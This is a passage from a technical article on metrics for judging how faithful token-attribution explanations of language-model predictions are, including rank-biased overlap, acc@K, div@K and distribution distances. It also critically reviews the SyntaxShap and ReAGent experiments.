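Fagin and colleagues also adapt Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each item has moved. An item missing from a list counts as being in place K + 1. At K = 4, "studio" and "company" each move one place under mask A, for a total of 2. Mask B's total is 12, out of a maximum of 20 for lists with nothing in common. Two top-ten lists with the same items in opposite orders have a total of 50 out of a maximum of 110, just under half.

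Plain overlap carries considerably less information than these measures. Fagin and colleagues used every possible top-ten list drawn from 20 items to test how well one distance from a fixed list predicts another. They rounded the distances to two decimal places, so the uncertainty could be at most two digits. Knowing the plain overlap left an average of 1.41 digits of uncertainty about the average overlap, while knowing the average overlap left only 0.58 digits about the plain overlap.

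Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to the top of the list and doesn't need a fixed K:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

A_d is the overlap at depth d, which *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) calls the agreement at depth d. For one input, it equals acc@d. The parameter p, which is unrelated to top-p sampling, is the probability that an imagined reader of a list of search results goes on from each result to the next. RBO is the average overlap at the depth where this reader stops. The reader stops at an average depth of 2 for p = .5 and 10 for p = .9.

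The choice of p can change which explanation scores higher. If we treat the overlap as complete after the eight tokens in the film example, mask A scores .90 and mask B .78 at p = .9. At p = .5, mask B scores higher, by .72 to .50, because first place gets half of the weight. A strongly top-weighted measure has the same problem as flips, since it penalises mask A for swapping two tokens that were almost equally probable.

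RBO also needs care when the evaluator can see only part of the ranking, as when a commercial model returns only its top few tokens. Stopping the sum at depth K gives a lower bound, as *Don't Measure Once* notes, because any overlap further down would only raise the score. This bound can be far too low. At p = .9, two identical top-ten lists reach only 1 − .9¹⁰ ≈ .65. Webber and colleagues therefore also give an upper bound and an estimate between the two. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, by Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, describes a software toolkit for such measurements.

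None of these measures fixes the problem in the Tokyo example. "Tokyo" is the only shared token at every depth down to ten, so the overlap at depth d is 1/d and the average over these depths is .29. Rank is a poor substitute for probability here because the second-ranked token may have a probability of .28, as in the film sentence, or .0033.

### Weighting the overlap by probability

A decoder draws tokens according to their probabilities, which suggests using those as the weights. One version takes the tokens in the full input's top-K set and asks what share of their combined probability belongs to tokens that are also in the masked input's set:

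weighted overlap = Σ P(shared top-K tokens) / Σ P(full input's top-K tokens)

The Tokyo example now scores .97/1.00 = .97. At K = 4, mask A still scores 1, and mask B scores .30/.84 ≈ .36.

The weights come from P alone, so a token keeps its full weight as long as it stays in the masked input's set. At K = 5, "company" returns to the set under mask B, in fifth place. Its probability has fallen from .28 to .06, but it still adds .28 to the numerator, and the weighted overlap rises to .58/.90 ≈ .64. With weights from Q, the score would be .36/.90 = .40. Evaluators who report a weighted overlap should say which distribution supplied the weights.

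### Is the target still in the top K?

A looser test checks only whether a single target token is among the model's top K predictions for the masked input. Zhao and Shan use it in their attribution method, ReAGent, to decide when to stop. ReAGent begins with random importance scores. In each round it replaces a random selection of the input tokens with words suggested by RoBERTa, another language model, and adjusts the scores according to how much the target's probability falls. It then replaces the 70 per cent of tokens with the lowest scores and stops if the target is among the model's top three predictions.

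This is a sensible way to allow for near-ties. With "studio" as the target, mask A passes, although it would fail a test of the top token because "studio" is now in second place. But mask B also passes, since "studio" is still first and the presence of "the" and "and" in second and third place doesn't affect the result. With "company" as the target, mask A would pass and mask B would fail.

Passing reveals little about the target's probability. A token in third place has a probability of at most 1/3, and if the first two tokens together have .97, it has at most .03. A target that started at .95 could therefore lose nearly all of its probability and still pass. Failing is more informative when the target started well ahead, because it must then have fallen behind at least three other tokens.

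The result also depends on what replaces the missing words. With replacements predicted by RoBERTa, Zhao and Shan found that ReAGent stopped after an average of 108 to 364 rounds, depending on the model. With random tokens from the vocabulary, it took 3,126 to 4,878 rounds.

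## Change in the probability of the top-K predictions

Acc@K gives a token with a probability of .97 the same weight as one with .003. Amara and colleagues introduced a companion metric that uses the probabilities themselves. They call it "probability divergence at K", or div@K, and define it for a keep test:

div@K = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ [f_ŷₖ(xᵢ) − f_ŷₖ(x̃ᵢ)], with k running from 0 to K

Here ŷₖ is the kth most probable next token for the full input xᵢ, and x̃ᵢ is the masked input. The evaluator takes the K most probable tokens for the full input, adds up the drops in their probabilities after masking, and averages the totals over N inputs. A lower score is better in a keep test, but the reverse would be true in a removal test. At K = 1, div@K is the same as fidelity.

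For a single input, the sum has a simpler form. If T is the full input's top-K set, then

div@K = P(T) − Q(T)

where P(T) and Q(T) are the combined probabilities of those K tokens before and after masking. In the film sentence at K = 4, "studio", "company", "firm" and "corporation" have a combined probability of .84. Under mask A they still have .84, so div@4 is 0. Under mask B they have .43, so div@4 is .41. In other words, a model that samples would produce one of the four words in about 84 draws out of 100 before masking, and in about 43 under mask B.

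Div@K also gives a sensible value in the Tokyo example, where acc@10 was only .1. The original top ten tokens had all the probability, and the mask moved .04 of it to other tokens, so div@10 is .04.

### Sum, index and name

Amara and colleagues describe div@K as an "average difference", but their formula averages only over inputs and sums over tokens. Their div@10 scores, which range from .239 to .786, are consistent with a sum but too high for an average over tokens. Ten probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average of ten drops cannot exceed .1.

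The index is also a problem, because a sum from 0 to K has K + 1 terms, which would make eleven for div@10. Amara and colleagues describe ŷₖ as the "top kth prediction", so they presumably meant the sum to start at 1. A program that summed from 0 to K would add "crew" to the film example and give mask B a div@4 of .44 instead of .41. Anyone who reimplements the metric should state how many tokens it sums over.

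The name is also misleading. In mathematics, a divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Div@K can be negative, and it can be zero when the distributions differ, as under mask A.

### How div@K changes with K

| K | Mask A | Mask B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | .22 |
| 3 | .01 | .34 |
| 4 | 0 | .41 |
| 5 | 0 | .44 |
| 6 | 0 | .22 |
| 7 | 0 | .07 |
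| 8 | 0 | 0 |

A larger K does not always make the score more sensitive, because each extra token raises the score if that token lost probability and lowers the score if it gained probability. Mask B's score climbs to .44 at K = 5, because "company", "firm", "corporation" and "crew" all lost probability. The sixth token, "the", gained .22, which halves the score. K = 8 covers the whole vocabulary, so both distributions add up to 1 and every mask scores 0.

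K = 10 is far smaller than a real vocabulary, but the score can still fall long before K reaches the vocabulary size. If "the" is among the top ten predictions for the full input and masking makes function words more likely, the rise in the probability of "the" offsets drops for other tokens in the set.

The tie between "and" and "set" for seventh place also affects div@7, which for mask B is .07 if the software counts "and" as seventh, or .15 if it counts "set".

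As with fidelity, the possible range of the score depends on the input. It runs from P(T) − 1 to P(T), which is −.16 to .84 for the film sentence at K = 4. Dividing the score by P(T) gives the share of the original probability that was lost, which for mask B is .41/.84, or about .49.

Temperature changes the score as well, unlike acc@K. At T = 0.5, mask B's div@4 rises from .41 to .50.

The evaluator must also choose whether to use the probabilities from before or after the decoder removes unlikely tokens. Suppose the decoder uses top-k sampling with k = 4, and the evaluator sets K = 4 and uses the rescaled probabilities. P(T) is then exactly 1, so div@4 cannot be negative. It equals the chance that a token sampled after masking is one the decoder could not have produced before masking. Under mask B, the decoder draws from "studio", "the", "and" and "set", so this chance is .54/.84, or about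 .64. This version would suit the models that Amara and colleagues describe, which use top-k sampling, but their formula refers only to the model's predicted probability.

### Gains, cancellation and swaps

A mask can raise the total probability of the original top-K tokens. If the total for the four film words rose from .84 to .94, div@4 would be −.10. A mask that left every probability unchanged would score 0, so an evaluator who chose the lowest score would pick the mask that changed the probabilities.

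Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the keep test. If the test is meant to measure only whether the kept words are enough to produce one of the four continuations, a rise in the probability of those continuations counts in the explanation's favour, as a negative sufficiency score does in *ERASER*. If it is meant to measure whether the mask preserved the model's prediction, a rise of .10 is as large a change as a fall of .10.

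As with fidelity, opposite changes on different inputs can also cancel in the average.

A more serious problem is that div@K doesn't change when probability moves between tokens inside the set. Suppose the model gives "studio" .70, "company" .14, "firm" .07 and "corporation" .05 on the full input, and a mask swaps the probabilities of "studio" and "company". The four tokens' total probability is still .96, so div@4 is 0. They are also still the top four, so acc@4 is 1. But sampling from the model would now produce "company" 70% of the time instead of 14%.

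Fidelity detects this change, with a score of .70 − .14 = .56, because the swap involves the most probable token. This is a good reason to report fidelity alongside the two top-K metrics, but it misses swaps among the other tokens. If "company" (.28) and "corporation" (.10) swap probabilities in the original film distribution, "studio" is still the most probable token at .30, so fidelity is 0, div@4 is 0 and acc@4 is 1, even though .18 of the probability has moved.

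### Absolute differences

The obvious repair is to drop the signs before adding:

absolute div@K = Σₖ |P(ŷₖ) − Q(ŷₖ)|, with k running from 1 to K

For the swap between "studio" and "company", this metric equals .56 + .56 = 1.12. For the film sentence at K = 4, it is .06 for mask A and .41 for mask B. The metric is never negative, so gains on one input cannot cancel losses on another. It also never falls as K grows. For example, mask B's score rises from .44 at K = 5 to .88 at K = 8.

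The evaluator has to take the absolute value for each token to detect the swap. Taking it once per input, as |P(T) − Q(T)|, keeps changes on different inputs from cancelling out, but the swap would still score 0.

Absolute differences also have drawbacks. The score can approach 2, which is an awkward scale. More importantly, the score no longer shows whether probabilities rose or fell. A mask that raises the probability of "studio" by .10 contributes the same amount as a mask that lowers it by .10. The signed and absolute versions use the same probabilities, so an evaluator can report both without running the model again.

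Both versions are also unaffected by how the tokens outside the top K share their probability. At K = 4, mask B's score would be the same if the lost .41 had gone to "crew" instead of mostly to "the" and "and". Amara and colleagues suggest that future measures might distinguish shifts between kinds of tokens, such as from content words to function words, which would separate these two cases.

When a commercial model returns only its most probable tokens, div@K can be impossible to compute exactly. It requires the new probabilities of the *old* top tokens, some of which may have dropped off the list, whereas Acc@K requires only the two lists. If a service returned only the top four tokens under mask B, the evaluator would see "studio", "the", "and" and "set", with a combined probability of .84. "Company", "firm" and "corporation" could have a combined probability anywhere from 0 to the remaining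 .16, so div@4 could be anywhere from .38 to .54.

### The SyntaxShap experiment

Amara and colleagues used div@10, acc@10 and fidelity to test SyntaxShap, their attribution method. SyntaxShap starts from a dependency tree, a diagram of a sentence's grammar that usually has the main verb at the top and the words that depend on it below. It averages a word's contribution over combinations of the other words, using only combinations that include all the words at higher levels before any word at a lower level. A variant, SyntaxShap-W, divides each word's score by its level, so words near the top of the tree count for more.

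They tested seven methods: the two SyntaxShap variants, random scores, LIME, feature ablation, Shapley sampling (which estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the words) and Partition (which groups words into clusters before computing Shapley values).

The models were GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023. Both are now well behind the state of the art, so the results are evidence about the metrics and these two models but may not carry over to current ones.

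Amara and colleagues took the sentences from three datasets. Generics contains general statements of fact, such as the film sentence. ROCStories contains everyday stories, which they split into single sentences. Negation pairs short sentences with their negated versions. They cut the last token off each sentence and had the model predict the next token. They kept sentences of 5 to 15 tokens without punctuation, partly to limit computation. For GPT-2, this left 3,568 sentences in Generics, 1,592 in ROCStories and 534 in Negation. Mistral had the same number in Negation and slightly fewer in the other two.

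The table gives div@10 when the mask kept the highest-scoring half of the words and hid the rest from the model's attention. The scores are means over four random seeds, and lower is better.

| Method | Mistral: Negation | Mistral: Generics | Mistral: ROCStories | GPT-2: Negation | GPT-2: Generics | GPT-2: ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .574 | .711 | .657 | .501 | .572 | .578 |
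| LIME | .577 | .689 | .660 | .555 | .590 | .591 |
| Feature ablation | .594 | .760 | .705 | .239 | .257 | .253 |
| Shapley sampling | .684 | .786 | .723 | .251 | .283 | .284 |
| Partition | .599 | .708 | .667 | .462 | .546 | .551 |
| SyntaxShap | .499 | .638 | .612 | .273 | .350 | .357 |
| SyntaxShap-W | .449 | .674 | .637 | .259 | .429 | .414 |

On every dataset, a SyntaxShap variant scores best for Mistral and feature ablation scores best for GPT-2. Shapley sampling is close behind feature ablation on GPT-2.

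P(T) depends only on the full input, so it is the same for every method tested on the same sentences, and a difference in div@10 between methods is a difference in Q(T). On Negation with Mistral, the original top ten predictions had .125 more probability, on average, when the model was given the words SyntaxShap-W kept than when it was given randomly chosen words. On ROCStories, SyntaxShap's advantage over random words was .045.

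Even the best explanations on Mistral lost much of the probability of the original top ten predictions. With half the words kept, SyntaxShap's div@10 on Generics was .638, so those predictions kept at most .362 of the probability on average. This may reflect the severity of the test more than the quality of the explanations. Sentences in Negation average 5.5 tokens, and the mask leaves about three. Amara and colleagues found that div@10 stayed much the same for sentences of different lengths, but the mask always kept half the words, so longer sentences kept more words.

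The paper also leaves unclear how much its scores vary. It gives each score with a margin of up to .007, which it calls a variance. A variance of .007 would mean a standard deviation of about .08, larger than SyntaxShap's advantage over random scores on Generics with Mistral (.073). The margins are more likely to be standard deviations, in which case that advantage is about ten times the margin. Either way, the margins describe variation between seeds, not between sentences.

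### Why two methods do worse than random on Mistral

Feature ablation beat random scores by .26 to .33 on GPT-2 but did worse than them by .02 to .05 on Mistral. Shapley sampling beat random scores by .25 to .29 on GPT-2 but did worse by .07 to .11 on Mistral. A method that found nothing about Mistral should do about as well as random scores. Doing consistently worse means that the half of the words the method ranked highest preserved less of the prediction than an arbitrary half.

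The top-ranked words may affect the prediction without being sufficient to produce it. Feature ablation removes one word at a time, while a keep test removes many at once. A word that is indispensable in the full sentence can be useless when only two or three other fragments remain. A removal test on the same attributions would help to check this. If deleting the top-ranked words changed the prediction sharply, they were necessary but not sufficient. Amara and colleagues ran only keep tests. This explanation also does not explain why the same method did so well on GPT-2.

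The cause could also be in the software. Amara and colleagues took their code for feature ablation and Shapley sampling, the two methods whose results reversed, from the Captum library. A problem in adapting that code to Mistral would affect only those two methods. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by running a second implementation.

Differences between the preprint and the published paper are another reason for caution. The preprint by Amara and colleagues did not include feature ablation or Shapley sampling, and SyntaxShap had the lowest div@10 on both models and both datasets tested (Generics and ROCStories). For GPT-2 on Generics, SyntaxShap scored .512 in the preprint and .350 in the published version, while the result for random scores barely changed, from .578 to .572. The selection of sentences and the treatment of words that span several tokens both changed, but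 the published paper doesn't explain such a large improvement.

The preprint also included a method that computes Shapley values from every combination of words. It scored .518 on Generics with GPT-2. Shapley sampling, which approximates that computation, scored .283 in the published version. An approximation would not normally do so much better than the full computation, so the two versions probably differ in how the methods hide words or in some other part of the set-up.

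Amara and colleagues write that SyntaxShap "lags slightly behind" the two Captum methods on GPT-2. It trails feature ablation by .093 on Generics and .104 on ROCStories, and these gaps are larger than its advantage over random scores on the same datasets with Mistral. They add that feature ablation and Shapley sampling ignore the connections between words. That is a fair description of feature ablation, but it concerns how the method computes its scores, while the keep test is meant to evaluate the scores themselves. The results support the narrower claim that SyntaxShap beat random scores, LIME and Partition on both models, and that no method was best on both.

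The scores also do not show that explanations of GPT-2 are more faithful than explanations of Mistral, because random scores did better on GPT-2 too, by .07 to .14. The more probability a model concentrates in its top ten predictions, the further that probability can fall when words are removed. Div@10 never exceeds P(T), so the total probability of Mistral's top ten must have averaged at least .786 on Generics, the highest div@10 in that column. For GPT-2, that minimum is .590.

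### What acc@10 and fidelity add

Amara and colleagues present acc@10 and fidelity only as curves. The labels on the acc@10 axis run from .1 to .5 for Mistral and from .2 to .6 for GPT-2, so no method seems to have kept much more than half of Mistral's original top ten predictions, even when 90% of the words remained. Near-ties in probability around tenth place could explain some of that loss.

For Mistral on Generics, div@10 was between .638 and .786 with half the words kept, while the fidelity axis has labels only up to .30. Div@10 is fidelity plus the probability drops for the other nine tokens, so those nine must account for roughly half or more of the lost probability. This is good evidence that fidelity leaves out much of the change.

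It is harder to show that the extra information changes which explanation ranks highest. Amara and colleagues draw one ranking from the three metrics together, with the SyntaxShap variants leading on Mistral and trailing the two Captum methods on GPT-2. They describe no case in which div@10 or acc@10 reverses the order given by fidelity. Curves for neighbouring methods may cross, but the paper justifies top-K metrics by how sampling works, not by showing that fidelity led to a wrong conclusion.

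Amara and colleagues took 22 sentences containing "not", "no" or "without" for which Mistral's prediction ignored the negation. For example, it continued "A father is not a" with "father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80 per cent of these sentences. Because SyntaxShap also had the best faithfulness scores on this dataset, they conclude that Mistral's reasoning differs from what people expect.

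An average advantage of .125 over random words on this metric, across 534 sentences, doesn't establish that the ranking is right in 22 particular ones. The ranking may not be surprising either, since "not" could strongly affect the probability of "father" even though "father" is the wrong answer. The preprint had reported the opposite result on 15 sentences, with SyntaxShap ranking the negation third or lower in 80 per cent of them, and had counted this as agreement with human expectations.

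### A single-token explanation and a ten-token test

SyntaxShap's scores explain the probability of the top-1 prediction, but div@10 evaluates them on ten tokens. An attribution could identify exactly the words that led the model to "studio" and still score badly on div@10 because other words supported "company" and "firm".

One solution is for the attribution method to explain the quantity that the metric measures, the combined probability of the top ten predictions, instead of the probability of "studio". This is easy with SyntaxShap because the attribution for a sum of ten probabilities is the sum of the ten separate attributions. The result would share div@K's main weakness, since a word that only shifted probability from "studio" to "company" would get a score of zero.

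Amara and colleagues acknowledge that div@K and acc@K are a partial answer and that "further methods that address the stochastic nature of the models" are needed. In another 2024 paper, on the challenges of explaining text generation, they propose changing the explanation itself so that it reflects the probabilities of all the top-k tokens instead of one sampled output.

### Later use

Later work cites SyntaxShap, but there is little sign that other researchers have adopted div@K or acc@K. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes the experiment as showing high coherence and faithfulness. That is generous, because SyntaxShap lost more than .6 of the top-ten probability on two of the three Mistral datasets and trailed feature ablation on GPT-2.

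Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, who created SyntaxShap, use different measures in a later paper, *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025). They explain whole responses of up to 100 tokens, and judge an explanation by how similar in meaning the response to the masked prompt is to the original response. They leave SyntaxShap out of the comparison because SyntaxShap works on the probability of a single token. For most of their tests, they use greedy decoding to make the results reproducible, which also avoids the randomness that div@K and acc@K were meant to address.

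Other evaluations measure the probability of a single token. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) runs keep and removal tests on models including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and records the change in the probability of the correct next token. One of its datasets consists of factual completions, where a single token is usually an adequate target. *JoPA* (2024) instead measures how much masking lowers the likelihood of the whole original text, and also reports the KL divergence.

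Part of the reason may be that an evaluator who can run the model from its weights gets the probability of every token on each run, so tracking only ten tokens takes almost as much computation as comparing the full distributions.

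## Distances over the whole next-token distribution

An evaluator who has every probability in P and Q can compare the two without choosing a K. Common measures are total variation distance, Hellinger distance, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence. Each is zero only when P and Q are identical, so all of them detect a swap between two likely tokens, which div@K misses. They differ mainly in how heavily they weight changes in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, and for some masks that difference is large.

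### Total variation distance

Total variation adds up the absolute changes in probability and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of token i before and after masking. The sum is halved because any probability one token loses goes to other tokens, so every change would otherwise count twice. The result lies between 0 and 1.

For mask A, "studio" and "company" each change by .02, and "firm" and "corporation" by .01, so the distance is .06/2 = .03. For mask B, "company", "firm", "corporation" and "crew" lose .22, .12, .07 and .03, while "the", "and" and "set" gain .22, .15 and .07. These changes add up to .88, so the distance is .44.

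The distance is also the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. For mask B, this is the .44 rise in the combined probability of "the", "and" and "set".

The number is also the smallest possible chance that a token drawn from P differs from one drawn from Q, over all ways of pairing the two draws. One pairing that reaches this minimum uses the smaller of pᵢ and qᵢ for each token. For mask B, these values add up to .56. With probability .56, both draws are the same token, picked in proportion to these values. Otherwise, the first draw comes from the tokens that lost probability and the second from the tokens that gained it, in proportion to the size of each loss or gain. These two groups don't overlap, so the draws differ 44 per cent of the time. No pairing can make the draws differ less often, because the probability that both land on token i is at most the smaller of pᵢ and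 qᵢ.

Independent samples differed 79 per cent of the time both under mask A and with no mask, so comparing them did not show the mask's effect. The best pairing removes this problem, because the draws then differ 3 per cent of the time under mask A and never with no mask.

The distance also measures how easily someone could detect the mask from one sampled token. If the token is equally likely to come from P or Q, the best possible guess of its source is correct with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 72 per cent for mask B and 51.5 per cent for mask A.

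### Fidelity and div@K cannot exceed it

For a single input, the size of fidelity or div@K is never greater than the total variation distance. The proof is short. Take any set of tokens T. The change in its probability, P(T) − Q(T), equals the losses of the tokens in T minus the gains of the tokens in T. All the losses in the vocabulary add up to TV, and so do all the gains. The difference therefore lies between −TV and TV:

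|P(T) − Q(T)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

Fidelity is the case where T contains only the original top token, and div@K is the case where T contains the original top K.

The two sides are equal when T contains every token that lost probability and none that gained any (or the reverse). The original top five tokens meet this condition under mask B, so div@5 equals the total variation distance of .44. Mask B's div@K is smaller at every other K. For mask A, div@4 is 0, but the total variation distance is .03.

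When "studio" at .70 swapped probabilities with "company" at .14, div@4 was 0 and acc@4 was 1. The total variation distance is .56.

Because the bound holds for every input, it also holds for averages. For example, SyntaxShap's div@10 of .638 on Generics with Mistral means that the average total variation distance was at least .638. The bound doesn't show how the methods would have ranked by total variation, since a method with a lower div@10 could have moved more probability within the top ten.

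### Hellinger distance

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

It is symmetric and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. Mask A gives .023 and mask B gives .40.

The square roots give more weight to a change that is large relative to the token's original probability. Lowering a token's probability from .30 to .29 adds .00008 to the sum. Raising a token's probability from .0001 to .0101, also a change of .01, adds about .0082, nearly a hundred times as much.

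A Hellinger distance of .40 has no everyday interpretation comparable to "the draws differ 44 per cent of the time". Its square is easier to interpret because 1 − H² = Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ), which measures overlap. The overlap is .84 for mask B and .9995 for mask A.

### KL divergence

KL divergence from P to Q is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, for tokens drawn from P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

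With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Mask A gives 0.002 nats and mask B gives 0.65. Since e^0.65 is about 1.9, tokens drawn from the original distribution P are about 1.9 times as probable under P as under mask B's Q, taking the geometric mean of the ratios.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For mask B, KL from P to Q is .65 nats, while KL from Q to P is .72. KL from P to Q grows when likely tokens become rare, and KL from Q to P grows when rare tokens become likely. A keep test usually checks whether the original continuations stay likely, which favours KL from P to Q, but a paper has to state which order it used.

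KL has no upper limit. It is infinite if Q assigns zero probability to any token that has nonzero probability under P. The softmax never produces an exact zero, except through rounding, but top-k and top-p sampling do. If the decoder keeps only four tokens under mask B, "company" gets probability zero and KL from P to Q becomes infinite.

Even without exact zeros, one rare token can have a large effect. If masking lowers a token's probability from .01 to a millionth, the token adds .09 nats to the divergence, and if the probability falls to a trillionth, it adds .23. The two cases are practically the same for anyone sampling from the model, because the token almost never appears in either.

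KL's sensitivity to small probabilities can help in a removal test. Fidelity barely separated the two masks that lowered the probability of "studio" from .30, one to .003 and the other to .0003. The KL term for "studio" is 1.38 nats with the first mask and 2.07 nats with the second. The corresponding terms in the Hellinger sum are .243 and .281, so the Hellinger distance separates the masks only slightly better than fidelity does.

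### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is always at least half of P and at least half of Q, so no ratio inside the logarithm can exceed 2. The result is symmetric and cannot exceed ln 2 (about .693 nats, or one bit). Under mask B, for example, "company" has .28 in P, .06 in Q and .17 in M. Over all eight tokens, KL is .162 nats from P to M and .149 from Q to M, for an average of .155. Under mask A, the average is .0005.

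Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much information one sampled token provides about which of two equally likely distributions it came from. Mask B's divergence is .155 nats, or .22 bits, and the maximum is 1 bit.

### Where the four measures disagree

All four measures rank mask A well above mask B. Their results conflict on the Tokyo example, where masking lowered the model's probability for "Tokyo" from .97 to .96 and changed which nine tokens shared the remainder.

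| Measure | Mask A | Mask B | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | .03 | .44 | .04 |
| Hellinger | .023 | .40 | .19 |
| KL from P to Q (nats) | .002 | .65 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon (nats) | .0005 | .155 | .024 |

The Tokyo mask changed the prediction about as much as mask A by total variation, but eight times as much by Hellinger distance and about 45 times as much by Jensen–Shannon divergence. KL divergence is infinite for the Tokyo mask because the original nine tokens have a probability of zero after masking. Mask A only adjusts the probabilities of likely tokens, while the Tokyo mask replaces every unlikely one.

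The best distance to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Total variation is small for the Tokyo mask because someone who samples one token would hardly notice the change. The other distances are better for checking whether a mask has made rare tokens possible or impossible.

The measures do constrain one another:

H² ≤ TV ≤ √2 · H

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

TV² / 2 ≤ JS ≤ TV · ln 2

The first inequality holds for each token because the difference between √p and √q is never greater than their sum, so (√p − √q)² is at most |p − q|. The second line is Pinsker's inequality. For mask B, it bounds total variation by √(.65/2), or about .57, and the actual value is .44.

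Pinsker's inequality means that a small KL guarantees a small total variation, and therefore small fidelity and div@K. If the average KL over a dataset is .02 nats, the average total variation is at most .10. There is no guarantee in the other direction, as the Tokyo example shows.

Definitions of total-variation distance can differ by a factor of two, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for the sum of absolute differences without multiplying by one half. Its version of Pinsker's inequality therefore looks different but is equivalent. On this scale, mask B's distance would be .88.

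When the change is small, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is close to H², and KL is close to four times either one. For mask A, KL is .0022 and the other two are both .0005. An evaluator comparing good explanations in a keep test may therefore find that the three measures agree, and that the choice among them matters only for inputs on which an explanation failed.

All four measures also depend on temperature. Lowering it to T = 0.5 raises the total variation distance from .03 to .07 for mask A and from .44 to .52 for mask B. As the temperature approaches zero, total variation measures only whether the top token changes, so it approaches 1 for mask A and 0 for mask B.

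None of the measures accounts for meaning. Moving .10 from "studio" to "company" counts the same as moving it from "studio" to an unrelated word with the same starting probability. The Wasserstein distance addresses this by weighting each transfer of probability by the distance between the two tokens, which the evaluator must first define for every pair. If the evaluator set the distance at .1 between synonyms and 1 between all other words, swapping "studio" and "company" would contribute .056 instead of .56. Total variation is the special case in which all different tokens are equally far apart.

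### Hellinger distance in soft keep and removal tests

Zhao and Shan use the Hellinger distance in two tests called Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Zhao and Nikolaos Aletras proposed both tests for classifiers in 2023, as an alternative to removing the top-ranked tokens. Removal, or hard masking, treats all the selected tokens alike, even if one has a score of .9 and another .2, whereas a soft mask uses the scores.

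The mask works on the embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Let sᵢ be the score of token i, between 0 and 1. The evaluator keeps each number in the token's vector with probability sᵢ in the keep test and 1 − sᵢ in the removal test, sets the rest to zero, runs the model and records Q.

The version for classifiers measured the drop in the probability of the predicted label and counted any rise as zero. For language models, Zhao and Shan replaced this drop with the Hellinger distance, because the predicted token often lost nearly all its probability whichever words the mask removed. Write H₀ for the distance between P and the model's prediction for an input of all zeros. Then

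Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H(P, Q_keep)) / H₀

Soft-NC = H(P, Q_remove) / H₀

Higher scores are better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Soft-NS is the fraction of the distance between P and the empty-input prediction that the kept words close. It equals 1 if the keep test reproduces P exactly, and 0 if the keep test's prediction is at least as far from P as the empty-input prediction. Suppose H₀ is .60 for the film sentence. If masks A and B had come from soft keep tests, mask A would score (.60 − .023)/.60 = .96 and mask B would score .33. Soft-NC can exceed 1 because removing part of an input can move the prediction further from P than removing all of it.

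Zhao and Shan say they chose the Hellinger distance because it is simple, symmetric, and ranges from 0 to 1, but total variation also has these properties. They didn't test whether another distance would have ranked the methods differently. The Tokyo example suggests that it might on confident predictions, where the Hellinger distance depends much more on unlikely tokens than total variation does.

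### ReAGent and Noiser

Zhao and Shan used these tests to compare their attribution method, ReAGent, with seven others on three GPT models and three OPT models, with between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. The prompts came from three datasets. LongRA consists of prompts with one expected word, such as the one about a traveller in Japan, with a distracting sentence added. TellMeWhy contains questions about why a character in a short story did something. For WikiBio, the model has to continue an encyclopedia entry.

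Each reported value is the logarithm of the ratio between a score and the score for random attributions, so zero means no better than random. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Dataset | Soft-NC: ReAGent | Soft-NC: best other method | Soft-NS: ReAGent | Soft-NS: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongRA | 5.402 | 1.865 (integrated gradients) | 1.136 | .451 (integrated gradients) |
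| TellMeWhy | 4.504 | 2.161 (attention) | 1.024 | .045 (integrated gradients) |
| WikiBio | 1.982 | 1.906 (LIME) | 1.087 | .765 (integrated gradients) |

ReAGent has the highest average in every column here, and in 11 of the 12 columns when Zhao and Shan average over datasets for each model instead. The exception is Soft-NS on GPT-J, where integrated gradients scored 1.147 and ReAGent 1.008. Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from an all-zero input to the real one.

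Individual results are less one-sided. On WikiBio with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, LIME had a Soft-NC of 5.787, compared with 2.931 for ReAGent.

The scores also depend heavily on ReAGent's settings. Zhao and Shan tried seven combinations with the smallest GPT-2 model on LongRA, and Soft-NC ranged from 1.481 to 4.009. Three of the seven scores were below the 1.867 that Gradient SHAP, a competing method, scored on the same task. The main results use the highest score.

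The logarithms make very large ratios look modest. If they are natural logarithms, a score of 5.4 means that ReAGent's Soft-NC was over 200 times that of random attributions. Soft-NC cannot exceed 1/H₀, because no Hellinger distance exceeds 1. If the empty input is at a distance of at least .5 from P, the highest possible Soft-NC is 2, so random attributions must have scored below .01, which means their masks barely changed the prediction. This is possibly because the amount a soft mask removes depends on the size of the attribution scores, so random attributions may have removed much less of the input than ReAGent did.

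In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) used the same pair of tests on newer models. Their method adds random noise to the embedding of one token at a time. It first searches for the most noise it can add to each token without changing the model's top prediction. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn and scores the token by how far the probability of the original prediction falls.

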